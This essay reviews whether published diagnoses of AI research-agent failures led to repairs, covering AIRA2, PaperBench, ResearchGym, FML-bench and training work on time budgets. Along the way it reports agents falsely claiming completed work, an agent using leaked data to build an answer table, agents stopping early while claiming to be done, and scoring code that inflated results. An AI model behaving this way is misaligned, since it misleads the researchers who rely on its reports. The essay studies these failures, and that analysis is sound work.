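| Meng and colleagues, October 2026 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 of 30 runs raised the score | GPT agents stopped early |

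Basic coding and debugging have become less of an obstacle. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled days of GPU work that some of the models tested on InnovatorBench ten months earlier would have failed at. Poor checking, premature commitment and early stopping have persisted through several generations of models, but the reports' tasks differ too much to show whether these failures have become less frequent.

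The newest models may misreport their work less often. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 11 of 15 papers by Opus 5, 2 by Opus 5.5 and 1 by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which makes its own figure less trustworthy but can't easily explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. None of the three models produced a valid paper.

Failures that persist after publication are some evidence against a large roadmap effect. Published work reported in October 2024 that agents were ending their runs early, and two years later GPT-6 Sol was still doing it. Publishing that diagnosis was evidently not enough to get the problem fixed across the industry.

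But this evidence has several weaknesses. A failure can become much rarer without disappearing. Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that current agents can't do, so they will keep finding failures even if agents improve quickly. And developers need time to act on a report. Lee and colleagues tested models from around August 2026, the month the shadow evaluations came out, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether those evaluations helped anyone.

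Developers may also fix a failure by changing the scaffold. A scaffold that restarts the agent whenever it quits can get the job done even if the underlying model is as prone to quitting early as before. Reports on the model would then keep describing the failure after developers had worked around it.

The decline in coding errors doesn't show that published diagnoses worked, because developers sell coding agents and had reason to fix these errors anyway. A better test would run new models on an old benchmark with the same scaffold and check whether publicized failures had declined more than equally common unpublicized ones. The result would still be hard to interpret, because evaluators usually publicize the most conspicuous failures, which developers are likely to notice themselves.

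## Diagnoses that were followed by repairs

Some diagnoses have led to repairs with a measured gain. Two papers by largely the same researchers at Meta document the best example. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied what was holding agents back on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions. The following March, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, credited that work with finding three bottlenecks and built a repair for each:

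- slow experiments, because the agent had one GPU and waited for each job to finish
- a gap between the scores agents gave their own programs and the scores those programs got on the final test
- fixed prompts that gave the model a single reply in which to complete each step

### The original diagnosis

Toledo and colleagues started from AIDE, the scaffold that had done best in Chan and colleagues' tests. AIDE treats a competition as a search through candidate programs, each of which trains a model and makes predictions. It asks the language model to draft programs, fix the ones that crash and improve the ones that work. Toledo and colleagues call these requests operators, and they call the rule for choosing which program to work on next the search policy. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it nearly always picks the program with the best score so far.

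The researchers first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with two that explore more, but neither gave any real advantage. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to a program that looks worse, in case it leads to a better one, and evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and combines them. The researchers then went back to the greedy policy and rewrote the operators. The new prompts asked for simple programs before complex ones, showed the model only the earlier attempts relevant to the current step, and encouraged longer reasoning. The share of runs that won a medal rose from 39.8% to 45.5% on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. With both the new operators and tree search, the share reached about 47%.

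This is good evidence that the operators were a bottleneck, since Toledo and colleagues ran each competition 20 times and changed only the operators. But they made three changes at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The software environment, which nobody had diagnosed as a problem, may have mattered even more. When they ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own environment, it won medals in 45.9% of runs, against the 35.2% that Chan and colleagues had reported, a difference nearly twice the gain from the new operators.

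Toledo and colleagues also measured how much agents lose by relying on validation scores. An agent in a Kaggle competition can't see the answers to the final test, so it sets aside some of its training data and checks its programs on that. When the researchers instead picked each run's final program by its test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. When they also let test scores guide the search, the total gain was 9.4 to 16.6 points. For two of the four agents, picking the final program by test score was enough to recover the whole loss.

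Longer runs made the problem worse. Over 90 hours, the agents' validation scores kept rising while their test results leveled off or eventually fell, which Toledo and colleagues called overfitting.

The earlier paper did not test the other claims that *AIRA2* attributes to it. It kept to the benchmark's one-GPU limit and mentioned more computing power and multi-step operators only as ideas for future work. *AIRA2* nevertheless describes all three bottlenecks as findings from systematic ablations, although the ablations supported only the validation gap and the general importance of operators.

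### How the three repairs work

AIRA2 keeps a population of programs and has eight workers, each with its own GPU. As soon as a worker is free, a coordinator chooses a program for it to improve, or sometimes two to combine, without waiting for the other workers to finish. Programs with better scores are more likely to be chosen. In a population of N programs, the chance of choosing the one ranked r is proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵, so with ten programs the best is chosen about 45% of the time and the second-best about 27%. On competitions where training is slow, an agent with one GPU may test as few as 1 to 20 programs a day, and eight workers can test about eight times as many.

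The second repair changes who does the scoring. In older systems, the agent wrote its own scoring code and could split the data differently for each program, so the scores were not strictly comparable. Mistakes in that code could also go unnoticed. In one competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's code mixed up text and numerical labels. The scoring function then returned a perfect score whatever the program predicted, and the search ranked an unremarkable program as its best.

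Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the data once, before the search begins. The agent trains its models on 80%. A separate process uses another 10% to score programs during the search, and the last 10% to choose the final one. The agent never sees the correct answers for either 10% and gets back only a score. They call this Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

The third repair replaces the fixed prompts with a multi-step agent. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats this until it submits a program. It can inspect the data, try a small experiment or fix a crash within the same session. Under the old design, the scaffold had to send a new request to fix each crash.

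### What each repair was worth

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs on each. Their main measure is percentile rank, the position that the agent would have had on the competition's leaderboard:

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, where 1 is best. An agent that ranks 201st out of 1,001 gets (1,001 − 201) / 1,000 × 100 = 80. First place gets 100 and last place gets 0. Unlike the medal rate, this score rises when an agent improves from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard competition where no agent wins a medal.

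They then removed one component at a time. All the versions below use Gemini 3.0 Pro, except the last.

| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | Change at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | −15.0 |
| Without the evaluation repair | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | −15.0 |
| Without multi-step agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | −3.2 |
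| Without evolutionary search | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | −7.8 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 | +9.7 |

The evaluation repair has the best support. Without it, the agent made no progress between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system gained another 4.2 points. The repair's benefit is large, but its exact size is slightly uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, while the table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The medal rates in the table are consistent with about 101 runs without the repair and 90 with it, so some competitions may have had extra runs. If so, averaging by run and by competition would give different results.

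The 15 points for the GPUs are harder to interpret, because eight GPUs running for 24 hours do eight times as much computing as one. It is fairer to compare them at 24 GPU-hours each. Eight GPUs scored 59.9 after 3 hours and one GPU scored 56.8 after 24 hours, a difference of only 3.1 points. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours each, so running experiments in parallel does seem to help by itself. But most of the 15 points came from using more hardware, and developers hardly needed a published diagnosis to know that more hardware helps. The returns also diminished quickly, since four GPUs already scored 71.2 after 24 hours.

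The version without evolutionary search is more informative for a developer. Its eight workers started every attempt from scratch and never built on one another's programs. After 72 hours they had reached 65.2, barely more than the 63.5 that one GPU reached with evolution. Toledo and colleagues had found no advantage for evolutionary search with AIDE's operators, so a developer who generalized from that result might have left out a part that AIRA2 needed.

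Multi-step agents made little difference. The 3.2-point gain at 24 hours is within the uncertainty, since each score has a standard error of about 3.5. The measured gain also shrank from 5.5 points at 3 hours to 2.3 at 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts slow the agent without setting a hard limit on what it can achieve, although they still describe such a limit in their abstract. More runs would have helped settle this. Toledo and colleagues had recommended at least 10 runs per competition, preferably 20, because the ranking of agents can change a lot with fewer.

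The losses can't be added up as if each repair had contributed a fixed share. The four removals sum to 41.0 points, but AIRA-dojo, the agent from the first paper, scored 39.5 with the same model, only 32.3 points below AIRA2. AIRA-dojo differs from AIRA2 in other ways too, but the main reason for the discrepancy is probably that the repairs depend on each other. More GPUs produce more programs, which are useful only if the scores can identify the good ones, so removing either the GPUs or the reliable scores may lose some of the same gain.

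Switching to a newer Google model added 9.7 points without any change to the design. This gain was three times the measured benefit of multi-step agents and about two-thirds of the benefit of each of the two larger repairs. However, not every scaffold benefits this much from a better model. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE won medals in 15.6% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the margin of error. The two comparisons involve different models and competitions, but they suggest that a good repair can also determine how much an agent gains from the next model.

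How successful the repairs look depends partly on the measure. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a better percentile rank after 24 hours (81.5) than CobraAgent (72.7), a rival system that used one GPU and a mixture of Gemini 3.1 models. But CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of its runs, compared with 72.2% for AIRA2.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research. It beat the best published result on 11, but when they checked the code by hand, they found that 5 of those results relied on leaked data or some other questionable advantage. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the correct answers. The other six results looked legitimate. Four were predictions of molecular properties, with errors 8% to 29% below the previous best. The agent had mostly combined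 well-known techniques, such as averaging the predictions of several models.

So the improved agent was useful beyond Kaggle, at least on tasks with a clear score. The repairs don't address most of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues found in open-ended research, such as poor judgment about what is worth publishing.

### The correction to the overfitting diagnosis

AIRA2 also tested the first paper's explanation for why long runs went wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reject one kind of overfitting, in which the agent tailors its programs to peculiarities of the validation data. This would get worse the longer the agent searched, and the obvious remedies would be to stop sooner or to choose the final program with fresh data.

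They suspected noise instead. Part of any validation score is luck, because it depends on which examples are in the validation data. When an agent compares many programs, the one with the top score has usually been lucky. If 100 equally good programs get random, normally distributed scores, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. An agent that builds on the luckiest program can go wrong even if it hasn't tailored any program to the validation data.

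To find out which explanation was right, they first let agents score their own programs, as the earlier systems had done. Performance peaked early and then declined, as Toledo and colleagues had reported. Next they used the fixed, hidden split, and performance kept improving for 72 hours. Finally, they compared two ways of choosing the final program from that search, one based on the 10% of the data that the search had optimized against and the other on the 10% that it had never used. If the agent had been overfitting, the first method's choices should have become worse as the search went on, but those choices kept improving and were nearly as good as the ones made with the unused data.

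This is strong evidence against overfitting to the hidden validation data over that period. The cause of the decline is less clear, because the evaluation repair fixed the split, hid the answers and removed the scoring code from the agent's control all at once. The decline could have come from lucky splits, bugs like the false perfect score, or agents inflating their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame evaluation noise and mention all of these problems, but they did not remove them one by one. They also expect that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

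The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Toledo and colleagues had attributed the gap to limited validation data, and many researchers would call it overfitting when an agent picks the luckiest of many programs. But the distinction matters for the repair. Toledo and colleagues recommended better ways of choosing the final program. Judging by AIRA2's comparison, a developer who followed this advice by saving fresh data for the final choice would probably have gained very little. The larger gain came from making scores reliable throughout the search. Toledo and colleagues had correctly located a serious problem, which was enough to guide the work even though their explanation needed correcting.

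### What publication contributed

Nineteen of the 25 people who wrote *AIRA2* had also written the first paper, so they would have known about the bottlenecks even if they had never published them. The case is good evidence that diagnosis can guide capability work, but almost no evidence that publishing a diagnosis does.

Evidence of a roadmap effect would have to come from other groups. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared AIRA2 with rival agents on the same 30 competitions. The table shows the agents that used the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, for 24 hours.

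| Agent | GPUs | Percentile rank | Runs that won a medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | 1 | 39.5 | 25.8 |
| PiEvolve | 1 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| AIRA2, one GPU | 1 | 56.8 | 41.1 |
| MARS | 1 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| MLEvolve | 1 | 64.1 | 57.8 |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 1 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| MARS+ | 2 | 69.9 | 64.4 |
| AIRA2 | 8 | 71.8 | 57.8 |

Other groups nearly matched the Meta team's results with much less hardware, and two of them won more medals. AIRA2 was at a disadvantage because it gave up 20% of its training data to get reliable scores. Still, AIRA-dojo could evidently be improved in more than one way, and some of those ways may have had little to do with the three bottlenecks.

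These groups could have read the first paper, which came out in July 2025, but their progress doesn't show that they used it. Several lines of work were already under way. Toledo and colleagues describe R&D-Agent, another system for MLE-bench, as concurrent with their own, and the first version of ML-Master appeared in June 2025. Builders could also work from AIDE and compete on a public leaderboard.

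*ScienceFlow* (2026), an independent system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, won medals in 70.2% of runs on the full MLE-bench within 24 hours, 4.9 points above the best previously reported result. Its introduction cites the diagnosis by Toledo and colleagues to support a warning that noisy evaluation, among other causes, may make an agent appear to progress when it hasn't. The warning is part of the argument for the system's design, which saves the agent's whole workspace whenever it gets a result so that it can go back if a line of work fails.

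That citation shows that the Huawei team knew about the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that the diagnosis changed what they built. Most of their argument concerns lost memory, dead ends and wasted computing, and for much of this they cite other papers. In its formal description, ScienceFlow also chooses its final result by validation score, a practice that Toledo and colleagues had found very harmful to results.

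Publishing the code may have helped others more directly. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a version of AIRA-dojo that generates 15 candidates at each step and uses a model to predict which are most promising. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711 with one version of the model and 0.729 with another. Choosing candidates with advance knowledge of their test scores would have given 0.759. The improvement required a working agent to build on, which a reader with only the list of bottlenecks would have had to write first.

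The public record on MLE-bench contains no clear example of an outside group that read this diagnosis, built the matching repair and measured the gain. Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a diagnosis led to a repair, because researchers sometimes cite a paper that supports a decision they have already made, and companies can use a diagnosis without publishing what they did.

### Diagnosis and repair in the same paper

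Other evaluators have diagnosed a failure and tested a repair in the same paper. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch within 12 hours. A language model graded the results against 8,316 criteria developed with the papers' original authors. The evaluators read some of the logs and noticed that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve.

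They then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which prevented the model from ending the run early and prompted it to work in small steps.

| Model | Score with the original scaffold (%) | Score with IterativeAgent (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

The scaffold helped the two models that had been stopping early but hurt the third, which had not. The diagnosis therefore applied only to some models, and a developer who used the repair on all three would have made the best one worse.

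The new prompts complicate this result. Starace and colleagues think the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and they suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 again if they had only removed the agents' ability to stop. The prompts may also account for much of o1's gain. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and in a comparison with human researchers on four of the papers, it made most of its progress in the first hour. If extra hours add so little, keeping the agent running can explain an 11-point gain only if o1 had often been quitting very early under the original scaffold. Otherwise, most of the gain probably came from working in small steps. An ablation with the old prompts and no way to stop would have separated the two effects.

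As at Meta, the people who made the repair already knew about the problem. Eight of the 13 people who wrote *PaperBench* had also worked on MLE-bench, which had reported early stopping six months earlier.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) derived a repair from a broader comparison of six agents on 18 machine learning tasks. Each agent kept its own way of deciding what to try next, but all six used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments. An agent had 100 attempts to improve on a standard method. Its score was the improvement divided by the full range of possible results, and anything worse than the standard method counted as zero.

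The simplest agent, Autoresearch, did almost as well as the most complicated, The AI Scientist v2, with an average score of 0.192 compared to 0.193. Autoresearch keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, while The AI Scientist v2 searches a tree of ideas in four stages. Zou and colleagues noticed that Autoresearch did well on tasks where small changes often helped, and got stuck where most changes failed.

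They therefore built AdaptiveSearch, which starts like Autoresearch but switches to developing several of its best programs so far in parallel after a set number of attempts without improvement. It averaged 0.208 and beat the other agents in 58.6% of comparisons, against 56.2% for each of the two previous leaders.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence that it works is weak. Zou and colleagues tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that had given them the idea, so they may have designed it around features of those tasks. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. An increase of 0.27 on one task would raise the 18-task average by 0.015, and the AI Scientist v2's results on one of the continual-learning tasks varied by about ±0.34 between rounds. A test on new tasks would be much more convincing.

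The comparison also raises doubts about how widely the earlier repair to AIDE applies. Toledo and colleagues had improved AIDE's operators and got their best results on Kaggle competitions by adding tree search. On FML-bench, their tree-search agent averaged 0.132, below AIDE's 0.178, and it came last in head-to-head comparisons. The test may not be fair, because Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and some of its supporting software, which could have contributed to the repaired version's gains. Still, a developer who wanted an agent for research tasks like these could not assume that the Kaggle gain would carry over.

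Developers can draw different lessons from different versions of the same benchmark. An earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), had eight tasks, and its results suggested that agents did better when they explored a wider variety of solutions. Seven months later, Zou and colleagues used 18 tasks and a different set of measurements, and found no relationship between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final score (a correlation of 0.01). Agents did slightly better when they moved far from the original code in a consistent direction. A developer who had spent those seven months making an agent's ideas more varied would have been working on something that made no measurable difference in the larger study.

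## Diagnoses that did not yield a repair

Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that their ResearchGym agent's greatest weakness was handling several experiments at once, so they gave it a tool to start training jobs in the background, check on them and set time limits. With the tool, the agent scored 0.132 on average (where 1 matches the original papers), compared with 0.394 for the ordinary agent. It completed 11.2% of sub-tasks, compared with 26.5%.

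### Why the parallel-jobs tool did not help

On the replay-buffer task, the agent launched three jobs, each training a different simulated robot to move. The logs were empty whenever it checked, so it concluded that the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, although a working job can run for a long time before it writes anything. It scored zero on this task. On the task of matching images with captions, the agent got no further than a quick trial with essentially random results, and on the materials task it produced nothing for the primary sub-task.

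The averages are weak evidence that the tool did harm. Garikaparthi and colleagues apparently ran this version only once on each task, and its average of 0.132 comes entirely from continual learning, where it scored 0.660, better than the ordinary agent's average of 0.40. The other four tasks counted as zero, but two of the three ordinary runs on the materials task had also failed to finish the primary sub-task. Judging by how much the ordinary runs varied, luck could easily move an average of five single runs by 0.15, so a gap of 0.26 is only suggestive. Garikaparthi and colleagues also describe the result inconsistently, calling the tool's effects marginal in one passage and warning in another that running jobs in parallel can actively hurt.

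The logs are more informative because they also show agents making the opposite mistake. In one continual-learning run, Claude Code was monitoring a training job whose log had stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. Between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening, it checked the log six times and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. It guessed that the program was buffering its output and kept waiting, but the job had crashed. In another run, an agent checked a stalled job for more than 55 messages while the log repeated the same opening line.

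Some agents gave up on a silent job too soon, and others waited far too long. The new tool made it easier to check a job's status but didn't help agents interpret the result. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute both errors to agents checking surface signs, such as whether a process exists or a GPU is busy, instead of whether the work is advancing. They report that simple prompting did not solve this and recommend training. A better scaffold might still help, for example by making programs write their output immediately and showing how long ago each log last changed.

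At least one later system coped with stalled jobs. *AutoRL* (2026) describes software built to supervise reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favor the ones that score well. During one long run, the software recovered from 11 failures, seven of them numerical errors that produced "not a number" values. After repeated errors and stalled jobs, it cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, switched part of the model to more precise arithmetic and resumed from saved checkpoints. This suggests that poor monitoring is not a fixed limit of language models, although the evidence is a single run of a specialized system, and "not a number" is a much clearer warning than an empty log.

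### Four remedies in the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues had a harder problem because their agents were writing whole papers on open-ended questions. In pilot runs, they saw several of the problems that later made the final papers fail, and they tried to prevent them.

In the pilots, the agents settled on an approach too early, so the team added a rule that no agent could start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a second copy of the model judged that it had explored enough. The rule did not work. The persona agent stopped exploring after five hours, and the detector agent kept exploring into the second day but committed to its main finding 40 hours early.

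The exception made this a poor test of compulsory exploration, but a stricter rule might not have achieved much. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tried it on small or artificial datasets, rejected it and moved on to something weaker. The trouble was at least partly how they tested their ideas, and the rule only controlled how long they explored. An agent that works this way for the full 48 hours may just reject more good ideas.

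More reasoning effort helped somewhat, but the main failures remained. In the pilots, which used Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and handed in barely readable papers within a few days. With reasoning set to "extra high" (the highest setting often timed out), they reviewed the literature properly, wrote better and worked closer to the deadline. Kirgis and colleagues had also revised the scaffold since the pilots, so some of the improvement may have come from that. They thought the pilot papers were too poor to send to the original authors, so no outside reviewer compared the two sets.

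The third remedy most directly tests whether a detailed diagnosis leads to a repair. After reading the pilot logs themselves, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the results, the full log and the OpenClaw documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and replaced one rule of thumb with another. None of the changes seemed to address the basic problems.

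That failure is striking because Fable 5 had much more detail than a published paper usually contains. In the *Meta-Harness* experiment, by contrast, a coding agent with access to full logs made large improvements to a text classifier's scaffold. But that agent could try a change, get a score and try again. Fable 5 had only two pilot runs and no quick way to tell whether an edit helped, because a proper test required several more days of research and an expert review. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so an unrestricted model might have done better.

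The fourth remedy was a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. Before each restart, another copy of the model reviewed the paper as a conference referee would, and the loop gave the agent the review. Kirgis and colleagues used this loop when they repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This was the run that used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing.

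The loop could keep an agent working, but it had no rule for pacing the work or saving money for the final stages. The loop may not have caused the overspending, because the model, scaffold and reasoning setting had also changed. The rerun did improve in one respect, because the agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

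These attempts leave open how much a better scaffold could achieve, because Kirgis and colleagues tried each remedy only a few times at most, and often alongside other changes. They found no repair for the main failures, even though they spent more than a hundred hours analyzing the logs, according to the companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Before the experiments, they had asked 12 collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix the problem if current models failed to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

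### What makes a diagnosis usable

The repairs that worked in AIRA2 had three advantages over these attempts. The developers had a fairly good idea of the cause, they could change the component responsible, and they could use Kaggle scores to check whether the change had worked. An accurate diagnosis can still lack one or more of these advantages.

Horstmann and colleagues found that agents kill healthy jobs because they misread processor time as elapsed time. Identifying this cause, rather than only describing the behavior, is enough to suggest a remedy.

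The cause of the more serious failures in the shadow evaluations is disputed. The agents may have lacked creativity or held on to an early belief, and the two problems would need different repairs. If an agent is stuck on a belief, a fresh copy with no memory of the failed attempts might do better, but if it has run out of ideas, the copy will probably run out too. The agents rarely started fresh copies for this purpose, so the logs don't show which explanation is right.

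Garikaparthi and colleagues provide some evidence that fresh starts are not enough. The more than 20 runs they examined on the continual-learning task all used the same basic recipe under different names. However, the agents were given a strong baseline method at the start, which may have led every run to that recipe.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) recommends scaffolds that detect when progress has stalled and push the agent to reconsider its hypothesis instead of adjusting more settings. This turns a vague complaint about persistence into something a developer can build. The paper also recommends storing findings outside the model so that they remain available after a session ends. But memory alone may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game and were still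 no better at it after 30 games.

*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) provides the clearest contrast with Fable 5's rewrite. It also describes an agent that repairs its own scaffold, but this agent works from error logs, and each proposed fix goes through code review and integration tests before engineers accept it. The agent can use a crash to work out roughly where to look, then run a test to check whether the crash has gone. No such test exists for whether an agent has become better at judging evidence.

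The table sorts some of the failures by where a developer would probably have to fix them. Several placements are judgment calls.

| Where to repair | Failure | What is known about the cause | Sign of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saving valid results in the wrong folders | The grading script expected a different layout | The script accepts the results |
| Scaffold | Killing jobs that seem to have run too long | The agent misread processor time as elapsed time | Fewer healthy jobs killed |
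| Scaffold | Exceeding the page limit | The agent had the rule but did not follow it | Page count |
| Scaffold, perhaps training | Misreading silent logs | The agent does not track whether work is advancing | Less time lost on dead jobs, fewer live ones cancelled |
| Training | Choosing slow software | Perhaps no reward for speed, or too few examples of newer tools | Better results within a fixed time |
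| Unknown | Sticking with a failed approach | Disputed | Expert review |
| Unknown | Drawing broad conclusions from weak experiments | Disputed | Expert review |

The failures near the top are easier to fix but mattered less to the outcome of the shadow evaluations. A scaffold that refused any paper over nine pages would have prevented the automatic rejection of both papers, but reviewers would still have rejected them for other reasons.

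### Could these diagnoses guide training?

Developers may be able to train away a failure that they can't fix by changing the scaffold. This is the best reason to think that reports of the failures at the bottom of the table could still be useful to them. Leading companies train their own models, and they could use a report of poor judgment or poor use of time to decide what to train for.

Wu and colleagues describe an agent on InnovatorBench that ran a model with Transformers, a general-purpose software library, when another library, vLLM, would have been much faster. They suggest that a time limit gives the agent no "direct, learnable feedback signal" in favor of efficiency. Alternatively, they say, the model may have seen too few examples of vLLM, which is fairly new. The fix would be a new reward under the first explanation, and more training data or perhaps just a line in the prompt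 under the second.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, built a reward of the first kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning for such agents rewards the score that a program gets, however long it runs. Their method subtracts a charge for time:

adjusted reward = score − (rate × running time)

The rate is an estimate of how much reward per second the agent could earn by using its time well, based on its best past attempts. If the rate is 0.002 per second, a program that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds gets an adjusted reward of 0.60, and one that scores 0.75 in 20 seconds gets 0.71, so training favors the faster program.

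Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, was trained on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Within the same time budget, the new reward improved results by an average of 19.2% over ordinary reinforcement learning, excluding the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements. In one competition, the ordinary version spent 13 seconds training a complicated model, while the new version trained a simpler one in 5 seconds and made better predictions.

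They also tried the method on a contest to train a small language model to a target level of error as fast as possible. The new version got below the target by a margin 85.7% larger than the ordinary version's, though this figure is relative and the absolute difference may be small. A separate frontier model wrote the code for this test, and the small model only proposed the changes.

Penalizing programs for the time they used meant that a program that crashed on its first line could get a better adjusted reward than an honest attempt, because it used almost no time. Tian and Yang had to count every failed program as having used the full time limit and add a penalty of 10 points.

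This is good evidence that developers can train agents to use time more efficiently when an automatic score is available. It is weaker evidence about the failures in the longer runs, where agents often stopped with time left and a penalty for every second could make them stop even earlier. When a project has a fixed deadline, unused hours have no value, so the agent also needs to learn when to use more time.

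Other work suggests that this kind of budgeting is harder to teach. *BAGEN* (2026) trained models to estimate whether they could finish a task within a budget and how much they would need. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed because the models learned to call every task impossible, so they first had to learn from worked examples. *Engagement Process* (2026) rewarded one version of a model only when it answered correctly and stayed within a stated budget, and rewarded other versions for correct answers alone. The comparison showed that a model can be very accurate without adapting its work to the budget.

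In both cases the budget was a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Timely Machine* (2026) explains why this may not carry over to research agents. Tokens are a good measure of time when a model only writes text, but tools add their own running time, and an agent can start a 10-hour training job with one short command.

None of this shows that the published diagnoses caused the training work. Tian and Yang's method appeared 11 months after InnovatorBench and supplies roughly the signal that Wu and colleagues had said was missing. But Tian and Yang cite a gap in the standard theory as their motivation, since it treats every action as taking the same amount of time, and they draw on decades-old mathematics.

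Training for better judgment would require a different signal. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a verifier able to judge research reliably could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning, and they see early signs of one in their AI reviewer, which never accepted either agent's paper. Its reviews included many of the human experts' objections, such as that the persona agent had chosen traits that made its task as easy as possible. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in the first review, that agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had requested.

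But rejecting bad work is not enough for a training signal, because reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts. A reviewer that rejects everything equally gives the model nothing to learn from. This reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it gave fatal and minor flaws equal weight. Since the agents mostly answered its criticisms by adding caveats, training on its verdicts might well make papers more cautious without improving the research.

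An easy first test would be to give the reviewer the original researchers' papers and the agents' papers, unlabeled. A reviewer that could not tell them apart would be useless for training. Even if it passed, developers would still need to know whether it could rank papers of similar quality, and whether its rankings stayed reliable once an agent was optimizing for high rankings.

Cost is another obstacle. A hundred attempts with the shadow evaluations' budget could use up to $300,000 in model credits, not counting GPUs, and each attempt would take most of a week. Garikaparthi and colleagues say even the much shorter ResearchGym tasks are too hard for direct training experiments, because only the leading models make any progress on them. Developers could instead train on smaller pieces of research, such as deciding whether an experiment supports a conclusion, but they would then have to show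 that the skill carried over to whole projects.

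## What developers would know without the reports

Leading laboratories use research agents all day in their own work, so they see far more failures than any outside evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 35 or so runs in ResearchGym would total about 50 to 105 agent-workdays if each had lasted the full 12 to 24 hours. At OpenAI's average rate, 9 to 18 researchers would run that much in a day.

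Running time is a crude measure, since most of those hours probably go to everyday tasks rather than whole research projects. But if agents often make a mistake, people at the company have very likely seen it before an outside evaluator writes it up.

### What the laboratories see

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company uses an AI classifier to review its researchers' agent sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Sessions like these are excellent failure data because each one records what the agent was doing, when a researcher objected, what the researcher told it to do instead, and whether that worked. Wu and colleagues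 had no such records when they tried to explain the GPU collision from the log.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Several public reports describe agents misreading their training jobs. OpenAI evidently already tracks how well its agents monitor training, and they have become fairly good at it on the company's own systems. Most public tests leave out writing serving code, where the agents did worse.

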